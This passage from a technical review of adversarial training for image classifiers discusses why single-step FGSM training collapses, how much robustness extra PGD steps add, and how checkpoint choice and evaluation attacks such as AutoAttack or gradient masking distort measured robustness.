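N-FGSM avoided collapse on CIFAR-10 at budgets up to 16/255, while PGD-2 training collapsed at the larger budgets even though it uses two attack steps. Some settings needed more noise than the default. De Jorge and colleagues used 4ε for a wider network at 16/255, and 3ε at 12/255 on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The default may also fail on unfamiliar data. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, Teymourian and colleagues measured 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack for N-FGSM and 35.54% for their own single-step method, SORA.

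### Gradient alignment

Noise makes the loss more nearly linear as a side effect. GradAlign, the remedy proposed in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, pursues that goal directly. It adds the following penalty to the FGSM training loss, multiplied by a weight that the developer chooses:

$$\Omega(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\;\eta\sim U([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big].$$

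The penalty is one minus the gradient alignment, so it depends only on the directions of the gradients. Minimising it keeps the gradient direction stable across the allowed region, so that one attack step remains a good approximation to many. Training has to differentiate the input gradients with respect to the weights, which made it about three times as slow as plain FGSM training.

In the study, even a network with one convolutional layer and four filters collapsed, so catastrophic overfitting doesn't require depth or a large number of weights. One filter had turned into an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its level before the collapse. In deep networks, however, the study could not find individual filters responsible for catastrophic overfitting.

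With GradAlign, FGSM training didn't collapse on CIFAR-10 even at budgets of 24/255 and 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. But all three GradAlign runs at 16/255 collapsed in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Tuning may explain the disagreement, since de Jorge and colleagues report that the penalty's weight has to change with the budget and the dataset. They found no competitive setting for one combination of network and dataset.

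### Overfitting to one perturbation size

GradAlign keeps the loss from becoming strongly curved, but its success doesn't explain why training would make it so. Teymourian and colleagues point to the size of the training perturbation. They attacked a collapsed model, trained at 8/255, with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at some sizes, such as 2/255, and stayed high at others, such as 6/255, a pattern they call epsilon overfitting. The loss in the one-pixel example has the same form, with a peak between two low points. Wong and colleagues had found a related sign in 2020. PGD perturbations against a collapsed model tended to stop short of the budget's limits, while those against a healthy model reached them.

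On this account, a fixed and fairly large perturbation lets the model lower the loss only where the training images land, leaving the space in between vulnerable. SORA therefore changes the step size as the loss changes shape. Let $g$ be the gradient at the starting point, $s$ its sign, and $g'$ the gradient after a step of size α. For a quadratic loss that curves downwards, the loss along $s$ peaks at a distance of

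$$t^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{s^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}.$$

On a linear loss the gradient doesn't change, so $r = 1$ and there is no peak to overshoot. As the loss becomes more curved, $r$ falls and the best step gets shorter. SORA replaces the numerator with a constant of 0.02, uses a running average of $r$ from earlier batches, and caps the step at 2ε. Each pixel value then moves by a random amount between zero and that step. The backward pass that updates the weights also produces the gradient $g'$, so no extra pass is needed.

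In an experiment on PathMNIST, the full method reached 45.56% accuracy under PGD-10. Removing the random amounts barely changed this (45.35%), but removing the adaptive step size reduced it to 17.23%. This is stronger evidence that overshooting causes harm than that training needs varied perturbations. On CIFAR-10, SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout, so adaptation can't explain its success there.

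Other experiments also indicate that fixed perturbation size is not the only cause of collapse, and that the direction found by a single step must matter too. PGD-10 training remains robust even when every pixel value ends at one of its limits, which gives all the perturbations the same size. FGSM with a random start varies the size of the change to each pixel value but still collapses at 10/255.

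### Drifting weights

Pan studied the weights instead of the perturbations, using a running average of the weights for comparison. After each batch, the average $\bar w$ moves slightly towards the current weights $w$:

$$\bar w\leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar w+0.0005\,w .$$

In the plain FGSM run, the averaged model's PGD-10 accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% while the current model collapsed. Pan then interpolated linearly from the averaged weights to the current ones and recomputed the training attack at each point. Along the 12 paths, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level and was no lower at the collapsed end. On the six paths recorded after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy fell by between 69% and 77% of its starting value.

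Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that barely changes the training loss. If so, the gradient does little to bring them back, and random variation between batches can move them far enough to destroy robustness. The averaged weights drift more slowly. In 11 collapsed CIFAR-10 runs from Pan and Yao's benchmark, the averaged model collapsed 6 to 24 epochs later in four runs and did not collapse in the other seven.

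The loss may be less flat than a 7.5% change makes it look, because Pan trained with label smoothing, which sets the target confidence in the correct class below 100%. At the strength Pan used, even a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.5, while uniform guessing among ten classes gives 2.3. If the measured loss includes the smoothing, a 7.5% change is a noticeable share of that range.

Because the running average of the weights collapses more slowly than the weights themselves, Pan uses it to recover from a collapse. After every epoch, Pan checks PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images and resets the weights to their running average if accuracy has fallen more than 8 points below its best value. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) had already argued that the key to fast training was retaining robustness when a collapse occurs rather than avoiding the collapse.

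Pan applied the reset to a single-step method with extra loss terms that keep predictions on clean and perturbed images close together. Two of four runs collapsed without the reset and none collapsed with it, when average accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45%. Timing was critical in one run, where a threshold of 8 points led to a final accuracy of 50.61%. A threshold of 10 triggered the reset one epoch later, after the averaged weights had already deteriorated, and the run ended at 7.94%. Resetting at a fixed epoch, without any detection, also rescued this run, so the averaged weights themselves made the difference.

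The reset did not fix plain FGSM training. Its best result there was 38.34%, about the same as the benchmark's result for plain FGSM, which already uses averaged weights. Pan attributes the failure to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. This is a problem for the explanation, because the measurements of the collapse come from plain FGSM training. If those weights move steadily in one direction, random variation isn't the cause, and a flat loss doesn't explain where the bias comes from.

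### Perturbations as triggers

Zhao and colleagues propose a cause similar to label leaking. They argue that the perturbations in FGSM training contain patterns specific to each class, and that the network develops a separate pathway that recognises them. The model can then classify a perturbed training image from its perturbation instead of its content. The patterns would act like the trigger in a backdoor attack, although nobody plants them. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a trigger pattern to part of the training data, and the model learns to assign any image with that pattern to a chosen class.

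They tested this mainly on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, using FGSM with a random start. One experiment added a penalty that pushed each perturbation away from the running average for its class, to remove any pattern shared within the class. Final accuracy under AutoAttack was 14.76% with the penalty and 0.00% without it. Collapsed networks also had unusually large weights relative to each layer's average. Unlike ordinary weight regularisation, penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable, with a final accuracy of 15.70%.

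Zhao and colleagues also tried a method used to remove backdoors. When a model collapsed, they fine-tuned it on clean images for one epoch and then resumed adversarial training. This restored stability for a while, but the collapse tended to return. That pattern is consistent with a learned shortcut, since training on clean images would not reinforce it and renewed FGSM training would teach it again.

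Other measurements fit less well with the idea that each class has its own trigger. Perturbations for different classes were clearly distinct before the collapse, but their distributions overlapped almost completely afterwards. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the class-specific part is weak and that other features hide it. Successful penalties are also indirect evidence, because GradAlign and N-FGSM prevent collapse without targeting class patterns.

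### What would separate the explanations

All three studies describe a single-step attack that stops working while the model continues to do well on the images it trains on. Two of them also recorded a change in the gradients before robustness fell. Teymourian and colleagues compared the gradient at the start of the attack with the gradient at the perturbed image, and found that the two began to diverge about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracies visibly separated. Pan's measurements of attack direction showed a similar early change. The explanations, which concern the shape of the loss, the movement of the weights and the information in the perturbations, could therefore describe the same event in different terms.

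The explanations differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. If the model learns a shortcut, whether from the size of the perturbations or from patterns in them, the loss should fall as the shortcut develops. Under Pan's explanation, it should stay almost level. The rise in FGSM accuracy from 43.5% to 86.7% in the earlier experiment supports a shortcut, while Pan's paths between checkpoints support drift. Measuring the loss without label smoothing, on the same batches just before and after a collapse, would be a fairer test.

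To test the trigger hypothesis more specifically, researchers could average a collapsed model's perturbations for one class and add the result to images from other classes. If the average acts as a trigger, the model should assign many of those images to the first class. If it doesn't, class patterns may accompany the collapse without causing it.

Two studies seem to disagree about where the damage lies. Zhao and colleagues suspect that outlying weights form most of the shortcut. Pan took the 20% of weight tensors that had changed most and restored their values from before the collapse, but PGD-10 accuracy rose only from 4.3% to 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse, so the damage in that network was widespread. The studies used different budgets, and removing the outliers from Pan's collapsed checkpoints would show whether the disagreement is real.

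### Collapsed runs in comparisons

A collapsed run is almost no evidence of how robust single-step training can be. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, plain FGSM training reached 0.00% robust accuracy, while adding a random start and using a step of 10/255 raised this to 46.06% with the same number of attack steps. Anyone comparing PGD training with the collapsed model would wrongly attribute the whole difference to the extra steps. Choosing an earlier checkpoint only partly solves the problem. Early stopping raised plain FGSM's robust accuracy to 38.86%, but its clean accuracy was only 71.14% because training ended while the learning rate was still high.

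Averages over random seeds can be just as misleading. Without the reset, Pan's method had two healthy runs with a mean of 50.67% under AutoAttack, and two collapsed runs at 7.57% and 7.48%. The mean of all four is 29.1%, which is not close to the result of any run. A method that reached 40% every time would have a higher mean, although its best run would be ten points worse. A very large standard deviation is a reason to check for a mixture of healthy and collapsed runs. In Pan's comparison, a single-step method called ELLE averages 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points.

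Leaving out the collapsed runs would hide a weakness of the method, because anyone who uses it faces the same risk. Reporting every seed, the number of collapses and the average of the healthy runs is more informative. On ImageNet, where training takes a lot of compute, even the ranking of two methods can differ between experiments. At 6/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* reported a collapse with a random start but not with plain FGSM, while de Jorge and colleagues reported the opposite.

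A few runs without a collapse don't establish that a method is stable. Pan notes that four such runs are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. By the same calculation, it would take 29 such runs in a row to show that the rate is below 10%.

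## What extra attack steps in training do to robustness and clean accuracy

Comparing runs that haven't collapsed shows how much robustness the extra steps themselves add. In most experiments on image classifiers, the first few steps provide most of the gain and later ones add little, often with some loss of clean accuracy. The gain varies with the perturbation budget and the dataset, and the choice of checkpoint can hide it or make it look several times larger.

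### From one step to sixteen

Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, varied the number of attack steps in training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. They used WideResNet-28-10, a network with 28 layers and 36 million weights. For each step count, they trained both on CIFAR-10 alone and with 500,000 additional images that another classifier had labelled. They evaluated every model with the same combination of two 100-step attacks with five restarts each and a 200-step attack with ten restarts. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

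| Training steps K | Step size α | Kα/ε | Clean | Robust | Clean, extra data | Robust, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10/255 | 1.25 | 70.31 | 33.48 | 76.64 | 41.79 |
| 2 | 5/255 | 1.25 | 87.84 | 47.75 | 92.34 | 53.93 |
| 4 | 2.5/255 | 1.25 | 87.98 | 47.91 | 91.80 | 55.49 |
| 8 | 0.007 | 1.79 | 86.32 | 50.05 | 90.99 | 57.93 |
| 10 | 0.007 | 2.23 | 84.85 | 50.80 | 90.93 | 58.41 |
| 16 | 0.007 | 3.57 | 85.90 | 51.31 | 90.73 | 58.87 |

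Without extra data, the second step adds 14 points of robust accuracy, and the next 14 steps together add fewer than four. The true benefit of a second step is probably smaller than 14 points. The one-step model also has unusually low clean accuracy, much like the early-stopped FGSM model of Wong and colleagues. Gowal and colleagues trained for 200 epochs and kept the checkpoint that was most robust on held-out images. If the one-step run collapsed, they would have kept a checkpoint from early in training.

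A shorter schedule gives a better estimate of the effect of extra steps. De Jorge and colleagues trained a smaller network, PreActResNet-18, for 30 epochs at the same budget. FGSM with a random start didn't collapse and reached 46.08% accuracy under PGD-50 with ten restarts. PGD-2 training reached 49.58% and PGD-10 training reached 51.33%. The second step therefore added 3.5 percentage points, and the next eight together added 1.75.

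In Gowal and colleagues' table, the step size α shrinks as the number of steps K grows from one to four, so the attack can always move a total of 1.25ε. From eight steps on, α stays at 0.007, so the total distance grows with K. The gain of 2.14 points between four and eight steps may therefore come partly from the greater distance the attack can move.

The gain of 0.51 points between ten and sixteen steps is close to the variation between training runs. Ten runs with ten attack steps had a standard deviation of 0.23 points, and the sixteen-step result comes from the better of two runs. The gain with extra data is similar, at 0.46 points, so a small real effect is plausible. Other training choices mattered more in the same study. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 added 0.88 points, and weight averaging raised robust accuracy to as much as 52.31%. Unless a ten-step and a sixteen-step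 defence match in such details, a half-point difference between them can't be attributed to the number of steps.

### Larger perturbation budgets

de Jorge and colleagues also trained models at budgets from 2/255 to 16/255 and evaluated each at the budget used in its training. Their comparison includes N-FGSM, the single-step method with strong starting noise and no clipping. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over three seeds, under the same evaluation attack as before.

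| Budget | N-FGSM | PGD-2 | PGD-10 | Lead of PGD-10 over N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.43 | 79.55 | 79.47 | 0.04 |
| 4/255 | 67.09 | 67.62 | 68.29 | 1.20 |
| 8/255 | 48.12 | 49.58 | 51.33 | 3.21 |
| 12/255 | 36.43 | 38.13 | 39.93 | 3.50 |
| 14/255 | 32.11 | 22.89 | 36.02 | 3.91 |
| 16/255 | 27.67 | 9.60 | 32.22 | 4.55 |

At a budget of 2/255, nine extra steps make no measurable difference, as expected when the loss is nearly linear. PGD-10's lead grows with the budget. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that the space of possible perturbations also grows, and that an attack with more steps can search it more thoroughly. The table may understate the effect, because the distance their PGD-10 attack can move is smaller relative to the budget at large budgets.

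PGD-2 training falls far behind in average robustness at 14/255 and 16/255 because the averages include collapsed runs. With three seeds, the averages and their standard deviations (15.26 and 13.37 points) are consistent with two successful runs near 34% and one collapsed run at 14/255, and one successful run near 28% and two collapsed runs at 16/255. By this estimate, a successful PGD-2 run falls between N-FGSM and PGD-10. The second step improves robustness when training succeeds, but it doesn't reliably prevent a collapse.

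### Datasets and networks

The dataset can affect PGD-10's lead over N-FGSM more than the budget does. At 8/255, PGD-10 training led N-FGSM by 2.09 points on CIFAR-100 and by 8.32 points on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The lead on SVHN grew to 11.52 points at 12/255. PGD-2 training on SVHN began to collapse at 8/255. Wu and colleagues found a similar contrast with WideResNet-28-10 under PGD-50. At 8/255, PGD-10 led by 1.51 points on CIFAR-10 (46.33% against 44.82%) and by 9.61 points on SVHN (51.64% against 42.03%).

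A more strongly curved loss could explain the results on SVHN. In de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, plain FGSM training collapsed at 4/255 on SVHN but trained without collapsing up to 6/255 on CIFAR-10. A single gradient therefore seems less reliable on SVHN, so additional steps have more to correct.

Extra steps don't always help more at a larger perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues measured a 1.25-point lead from extra steps at 16/255, slightly smaller than at 8/255. This can't be because the steps were too short to reach the edge of the larger budget, since their PGD-10 step size grows with the budget.

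The experiments don't show a consistent effect of network size. When de Jorge and colleagues replaced PreActResNet-18 with the larger WideResNet-28-10, PGD-10's lead at 8/255 fell from 3.21 to 3.05 points on CIFAR-10 and from 2.09 to 1.20 on CIFAR-100. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10 it rose from 4.55 to 7.49 points, but N-FGSM needed twice its usual noise to avoid a collapse in that setting. Their SVHN results can't settle the question because the published PGD-10 figures for the two networks are almost identical, down to several of the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

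Differences in training recipe can affect robust accuracy more than nine extra attack steps do. For WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, de Jorge and colleagues report robust accuracy of 52.58% for PGD-10 training and 49.53% for N-FGSM, which uses one step. Wu and colleagues report only 46.33% for PGD-10 training. Comparing the first study's N-FGSM result with the second's PGD-10 result would make one step appear to beat ten by three points. De Jorge and colleagues evaluated with ten restarts, which makes their attack stronger, so the evaluation can't explain their higher PGD-10 result. The two teams also used different learning rates, schedules and training lengths.

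### Small and large perturbations

Most studies test a model only at the budget used in training. Goodwin, Brown and Helus (2020), in *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations*, compared one-step and seven-step training over a range of perturbation sizes. They used an ℓ2 budget, which limits the overall length of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}\le\varepsilon .$$

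Under this limit, large changes to a few pixel values can use as much of the budget as small changes to many. Each attack step moves a distance α in the direction of the gradient, rather than using the gradient's sign.

Goodwin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1 and on Restricted ImageNet with ε = 3. Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's classes into broad categories such as dogs, birds and fish. They evaluated the models against PGD-20 with ten random restarts. On both datasets, models trained with one attack step had higher robust accuracy against small perturbations, while those trained with seven steps had higher robust accuracy against large ones.

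The step sizes offer a partial explanation. In an image with thousands of pixel values, a random starting perturbation almost always has a length close to ε and lies nearly at right angles to the gradient. The one-step attack adds a step of 1.5ε, which gives a total length of

$$\sqrt{1+1.5^2}\,\varepsilon\approx1.80\,\varepsilon .$$

Projection then shrinks the perturbation to length ε. Its component along the gradient becomes $1.5\varepsilon/1.80\approx0.83\varepsilon$, and the rest is noise left over from the random start. The seven-step attack uses steps of 2.5ε/7, and if the gradient keeps its direction, repeated steps and projections bring this component to about 0.98ε. One-step training may therefore behave like multi-step training with a smaller budget, which would favour accuracy on slightly perturbed images.

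Checkpoint choice may also partly explain the seven-step model's weaker results against small perturbations. Goodwin and colleagues evaluated each model at its most robust epoch. On Restricted ImageNet, the training times for eight processors imply that this was around epoch 10 of 150 for the seven-step model, before the first reduction in the learning rate at epoch 50, and around epoch 127 for the one-step model. If the comparison used these checkpoints, the seven-step model would have trained for far fewer epochs.

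### The cost in clean accuracy

Multi-step training usually lowers clean accuracy somewhat. In Gowal and colleagues' experiment without extra data, going from two steps to sixteen lowered clean accuracy by 1.9 points and raised robust accuracy by 3.6. The decline wasn't steady, since the sixteen-step model had higher clean accuracy than the ten-step models did on average.

A single-step attack can also produce more robust models if it uses a larger step or a larger training budget, but clean accuracy then drops more. The next table shows PreActResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 from de Jorge and colleagues, all evaluated at 8/255.

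| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with a random start | 84.05% | 46.08% |
| N-FGSM, step of 8/255 | 80.58% | 48.12% |
| N-FGSM, step of 10/255 | 76.49% | 49.77% |
| N-FGSM, training budget of 12/255 | 71.46% | 50.23% |
| PGD-2 | 81.41% | 49.58% |
| PGD-10 | 80.71% | 51.33% |

N-FGSM with a step of 10/255 is about as robust as PGD-2 training, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower. PGD-10 training is more robust than all the N-FGSM variants and has slightly higher clean accuracy than even the default one. At this budget, extra steps offer a better trade-off than a larger single step. Comparing only robust accuracy would hide most of this advantage.

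For models that already train with ten attack steps, a larger perturbation budget can improve robustness as much as more steps. When Gowal and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 9.6/255, they obtained 51.81% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 83.60% clean accuracy. Training with sixteen steps at 8/255 had given 51.31% robust accuracy and 85.90% clean accuracy.

### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

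Long training can reduce robustness by far more than extra steps increase it. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this problem in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) and named it robust overfitting. As PGD training continues, robust accuracy falls on test images but keeps rising on training images, unlike in catastrophic overfitting.

Single-step training can show robust overfitting without collapsing. When de Jorge and colleagues trained with N-FGSM on the longer schedule that Rice and colleagues recommend, the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 depended heavily on which checkpoint was used.

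| Schedule and checkpoint | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Long, last checkpoint | 83.18% | 36.56% |
| Long, best checkpoint | 80.80% | 48.48% |
| Short, last checkpoint | 80.58% | 48.12% |

De Jorge and colleagues found no sudden loss of robustness in the full training history, so a hidden collapse doesn't explain the decline. GradAlign, which adds a penalty to keep the loss nearly linear, lost about as much, falling from 47.86% to 36.17%.

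The two checkpoints of the same N-FGSM run differ by almost 12 points, while PGD-10 training led N-FGSM by 3.21 points on the short schedule. Comparing PGD-10's short run with the last checkpoint of N-FGSM's long run would inflate that lead to 14.77 points. Multi-step training also overfits, so the opposite mistake is possible. The last checkpoint of a long PGD-10 run could look less robust than the best N-FGSM checkpoint, even if PGD-10 had been ahead earlier in training.

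Training length affects robustness even when the best checkpoint is chosen. Gowal and colleagues selected checkpoints by measuring PGD-40 accuracy on 1,024 held-out images, and their ten-step models still reached robustness of 49.89%, 50.80% and 50.16% after 100, 200 and 400 epochs. With the additional images, robustness was highest after 400 epochs (58.41%) and fell to 56.98% after 800. The best length depends on the data and may also depend on the number of attack steps, so training every model for the same number of epochs can favour one of them.

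Weight averaging makes it easier to choose a robust checkpoint. Without it, robust accuracy peaked briefly after the second reduction in the learning rate, so infrequent checks could miss the best checkpoint. With averaging, robust accuracy stayed near its peak for about 25 epochs.

Wu and colleagues report the best accuracy each model reached on the test set during training. Selecting and scoring models on the same images makes the scores somewhat optimistic. This bias affects both their single-step and multi-step models, so it distorts comparisons with other studies more than comparisons within their own.

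Checkpoint selection has changed how much newer training methods appear to improve robustness. Rice and colleagues reported that ordinary PGD training with early stopping could match the robustness of the best methods of the time. Gowal and colleagues then applied early stopping to both PGD training and TRADES and found TRADES ahead by 1.11 points, so checkpoint selection didn't explain the whole difference in their experiment.

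### Stopping the attack on purpose

Friendly adversarial training is based on the idea that the strongest perturbation isn't always the best one to train on. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* argues that late attack steps can push an image far across the decision boundary, into a region of clean images from another class. The model then has to assign different labels to images it represents almost identically, which makes training harder and lowers clean accuracy.

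To illustrate this, the researchers trained an eight-layer network on two CIFAR-10 classes and examined the output of its seventh layer. Clean images from the two classes formed separate groups. After PGD-20 the groups overlapped heavily, but they stayed mostly separate when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. The experiment shows that late steps mix the classes inside the network, but not how much this mixing affects final accuracy.

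Friendly training replaces the maximum inside the training objective. Among the allowed images $x'$ that the model misclassifies by at least a margin ρ, it looks for the one with the lowest loss:

$$\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\theta,x',y)-\min_c L(\theta,x',c)\ge\rho ,$$

where $c$ runs over all the classes. In practice, PGD takes at most $K$ steps and allows only τ further steps after the first misclassification. Images that the model continues to classify correctly receive all $K$ steps, and setting τ = K restores ordinary PGD-K. As the model becomes more robust, the attack needs more steps to cause an error, so training becomes harder by itself.

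The motivation for the approach is that once an allowed perturbation has caused an error, increasing the loss further doesn't affect robust accuracy. From this, the researchers derived an upper bound on the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified, and showed that it is tighter than the bound for conventional training. However, minimising a tighter bound doesn't guarantee a more robust model.

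The paper reports competitive robustness and higher clean accuracy than conventional training. Pang and colleagues later tested the method and confirmed the gain in clean accuracy, but found that accuracy under AutoAttack fell by about 2.5 points. The results are therefore good evidence that the last attack steps reduce clean accuracy, but weaker evidence that training can omit them without losing robustness.

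Wu and colleagues tested two other ways of selecting training images, both of which create several perturbed copies of each image. The first keeps only the misclassified copy closest to the clean image, much like friendly training. With N-FGSM on SVHN at 8/255, it raised robust accuracy only from 42.03% to 42.56%. The second trains on every misclassified copy and discards the rest. It raised robust accuracy to 55.37%, above the 51.64% of ordinary PGD-10 training.

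Extra steps still helped when both attacks used the second method, with PGD-10 training reaching 59.38%. On SVHN, however, changing which images were selected improved robustness more than adding nine steps did. But on CIFAR-100, the same selection lowered N-FGSM's robust accuracy from 23.75% to 23.14%.

### Multi-step training as an upper bound

Researchers still judge single-step methods against multi-step training. In 2026, Teymourian and colleagues included PGD-2, PGD-10 and TRADES as upper-bound baselines in tests on six datasets and several architectures, including a vision transformer. These baselines are only expected upper bounds, and a single-step method with other improvements can exceed them.

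De Jorge and colleagues, for example, combined N-FGSM with GAT, a penalty that makes the model's output smoother around each training image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the combination reached 51.80% robust accuracy, slightly above the 51.33% of PGD-10 training, but had 2.4 points lower clean accuracy. At 16/255, it reached 27.87% robust accuracy, while PGD-10 training reached 32.22%. The PGD-10 models didn't use the penalty, so the result at 8/255 doesn't show that the extra steps were useless.

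Single-step methods also differ in robustness. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, Teymourian and colleagues measured 18.56% accuracy under AutoAttack for their own method, SORA, and 15.52% for N-FGSM, both at 8/255. This three-point difference is about as large as PGD-10's lead over N-FGSM on CIFAR-10. The estimated benefit of extra steps therefore depends on which single-step method is the baseline.

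## How the evaluation attack changes the measured robustness

A three-point difference in robust accuracy between two training methods can disappear or change sign when researchers use a different attack. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, so the lowest score among attacks with the same perturbation budget is the closest to it. If an attack misses many damaging perturbations on one model and few on the other, the first model will look too robust relative to the second.

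### Gradient masking

With gradient masking, a model's gradients are zero or point in unhelpful directions, so PGD can miss damaging perturbations that an attacker could find in some other way.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. The design of each of the seven defences caused the masking in one of three ways.

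| Cause | What goes wrong | How an attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A component has no derivative or a numerically unstable one | Run the component normally, but use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence alters the input or the network at random, so a single gradient is unreliable | Average the gradient over many random draws |
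| Vanishing or exploding gradients | A very long chain of computations makes the gradient too small or too large to use | Rewrite the input in terms of other variables, so that the gradient avoids the chain |

The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues was one of the two models that did not rely on gradient masking, and its robust accuracy stayed at 47%. Adversarial training adds no component that hides gradients, but a network can still learn to mask them, as happens when single-step adversarial training collapses.

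Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than attacks that use gradients.
- Random sampling finds damaging perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger perturbation budget doesn't make the attack more successful.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring the model's accuracy down to zero.

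The collapsed model that Teymourian and colleagues attacked showed the fourth sign, because FGSM did more damage at 2/255 than at 6/255. It wouldn't have shown the first, because PGD is far more effective than FGSM against such a model. The absence of one sign is therefore weak evidence against masking, and even the absence of all five doesn't rule it out. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticise researchers for treating the list as a conclusive test. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that the five signs don't cover every case of masking.

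### Testing with the training attack

Carlini and colleagues advise against testing a model only with the attack used to train it. Training rewards the model for resisting that attack, which it can do by masking the gradients the attack uses. The advice applies even to the strongest known attack, which may no longer be the strongest against a model that has adapted to it.

A test with a few more steps than the training attack can be just as misleading. Pan tracked single-step training through a collapse and measured robust accuracy with PGD-3, using steps of 2/255. The measured accuracy rose to 86% while PGD-10 broke the model. Three such steps add up to 6/255, so from the clean image they can't reach the limit of 8/255, and the attack can correct its direction only twice. Pan concludes that weak multi-step attacks can't reliably detect a collapse, and that evaluations mixing attacks of different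 strengths can rank models wrongly.

Longer PGD attacks can also make a model look much more robust than it is. Pan's two collapsed models had 25.62% and 24.61% accuracy under PGD-50, but only about 7.5% under AutoAttack. The PGD-50 results alone could be mistaken for those of a weak but genuine defence.

The risk grows when developers use a short attack to choose a checkpoint, because they search the whole training run for the model that scores best under that attack and may pick a masked one. In one of Pan's runs, the selected checkpoint had 43.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images but 7.5% under AutoAttack. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack was only 0.055, which revealed the problem. Multiplying the selection score by this cosine would have ruled the checkpoint out.

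### A defence that failed against a longer attack

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) proposed adding a penalty to adversarial training for differences between the logits of a clean image and those of its perturbed version. Logits are the scores a classifier computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. The paper claimed the best robustness on ImageNet at the time. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, it reported 27.9% accuracy under attacks that aimed for a particular wrong class, compared with 1.5% for ordinary PGD training.

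Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the released model with the developers' evaluation code. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 sharply reduced the model's accuracy. They then wrote a standard PGD attack and ran it until it converged, for up to 1,000 steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model predicted the attack's intended wrong class for 98.6% of images.

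They also plotted the loss around individual images. Near some of them, logit pairing had made the surface lower and bumpier than in an undefended network. An attack needed more steps to cross it, but at 16/255 both networks eventually had almost no accuracy. Logit pairing had slowed the attack without removing the damaging perturbations, so a 20-step test overstated the network's robustness. The developers acknowledged the result but said their published figure came from other models, which they had not released.

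Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested a wider range of models in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* and judged logit pairing less harshly. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, at a budget of 16/255. Logit squeezing, which was proposed alongside logit pairing, penalises large logits and needs less computation.

| Model | 10 steps of 2/255 | 400 steps of 4/255 | 400 steps of 4/255, 100 restarts |
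|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 27.0 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 23.6 | 11.7 | 10.7 |
| PGD training, half of the images clean | 18.6 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| PGD training, all images perturbed | 16.0 | 7.6 | 6.7 |

Logit squeezing looks the most robust by more than three points under the short attack but comes last under the strongest attack, where logit pairing keeps a small lead over PGD training. The short attack uses the same number of steps and the same step size as the attack in PGD training, and it overstates the robustness of the PGD-trained models by more than a factor of two. The ranking changes because the short attack overstates the robustness of logit squeezing by a factor of sixteen.

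### Why the number of steps is a poor measure of strength

Croce and Hein found that the step count alone is a poor guide to an attack's strength, so 1,000 steps are not always a safe test, even though the failure of logit pairing might suggest they are. They attacked MNIST and CIFAR-10 models trained with PGD and TRADES, running PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes between ε/100 and 2ε. The loss levelled off after a few steps, except with extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end. The level at which the loss settled depended on the step size.

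In the earlier one-pixel example, an attack with step size 2 alternates between δ = 4 and δ = 6, so a thousand steps bring it no closer to the peak than three do. When more steps stop improving the attack, it may have found the highest loss or may just be stuck.

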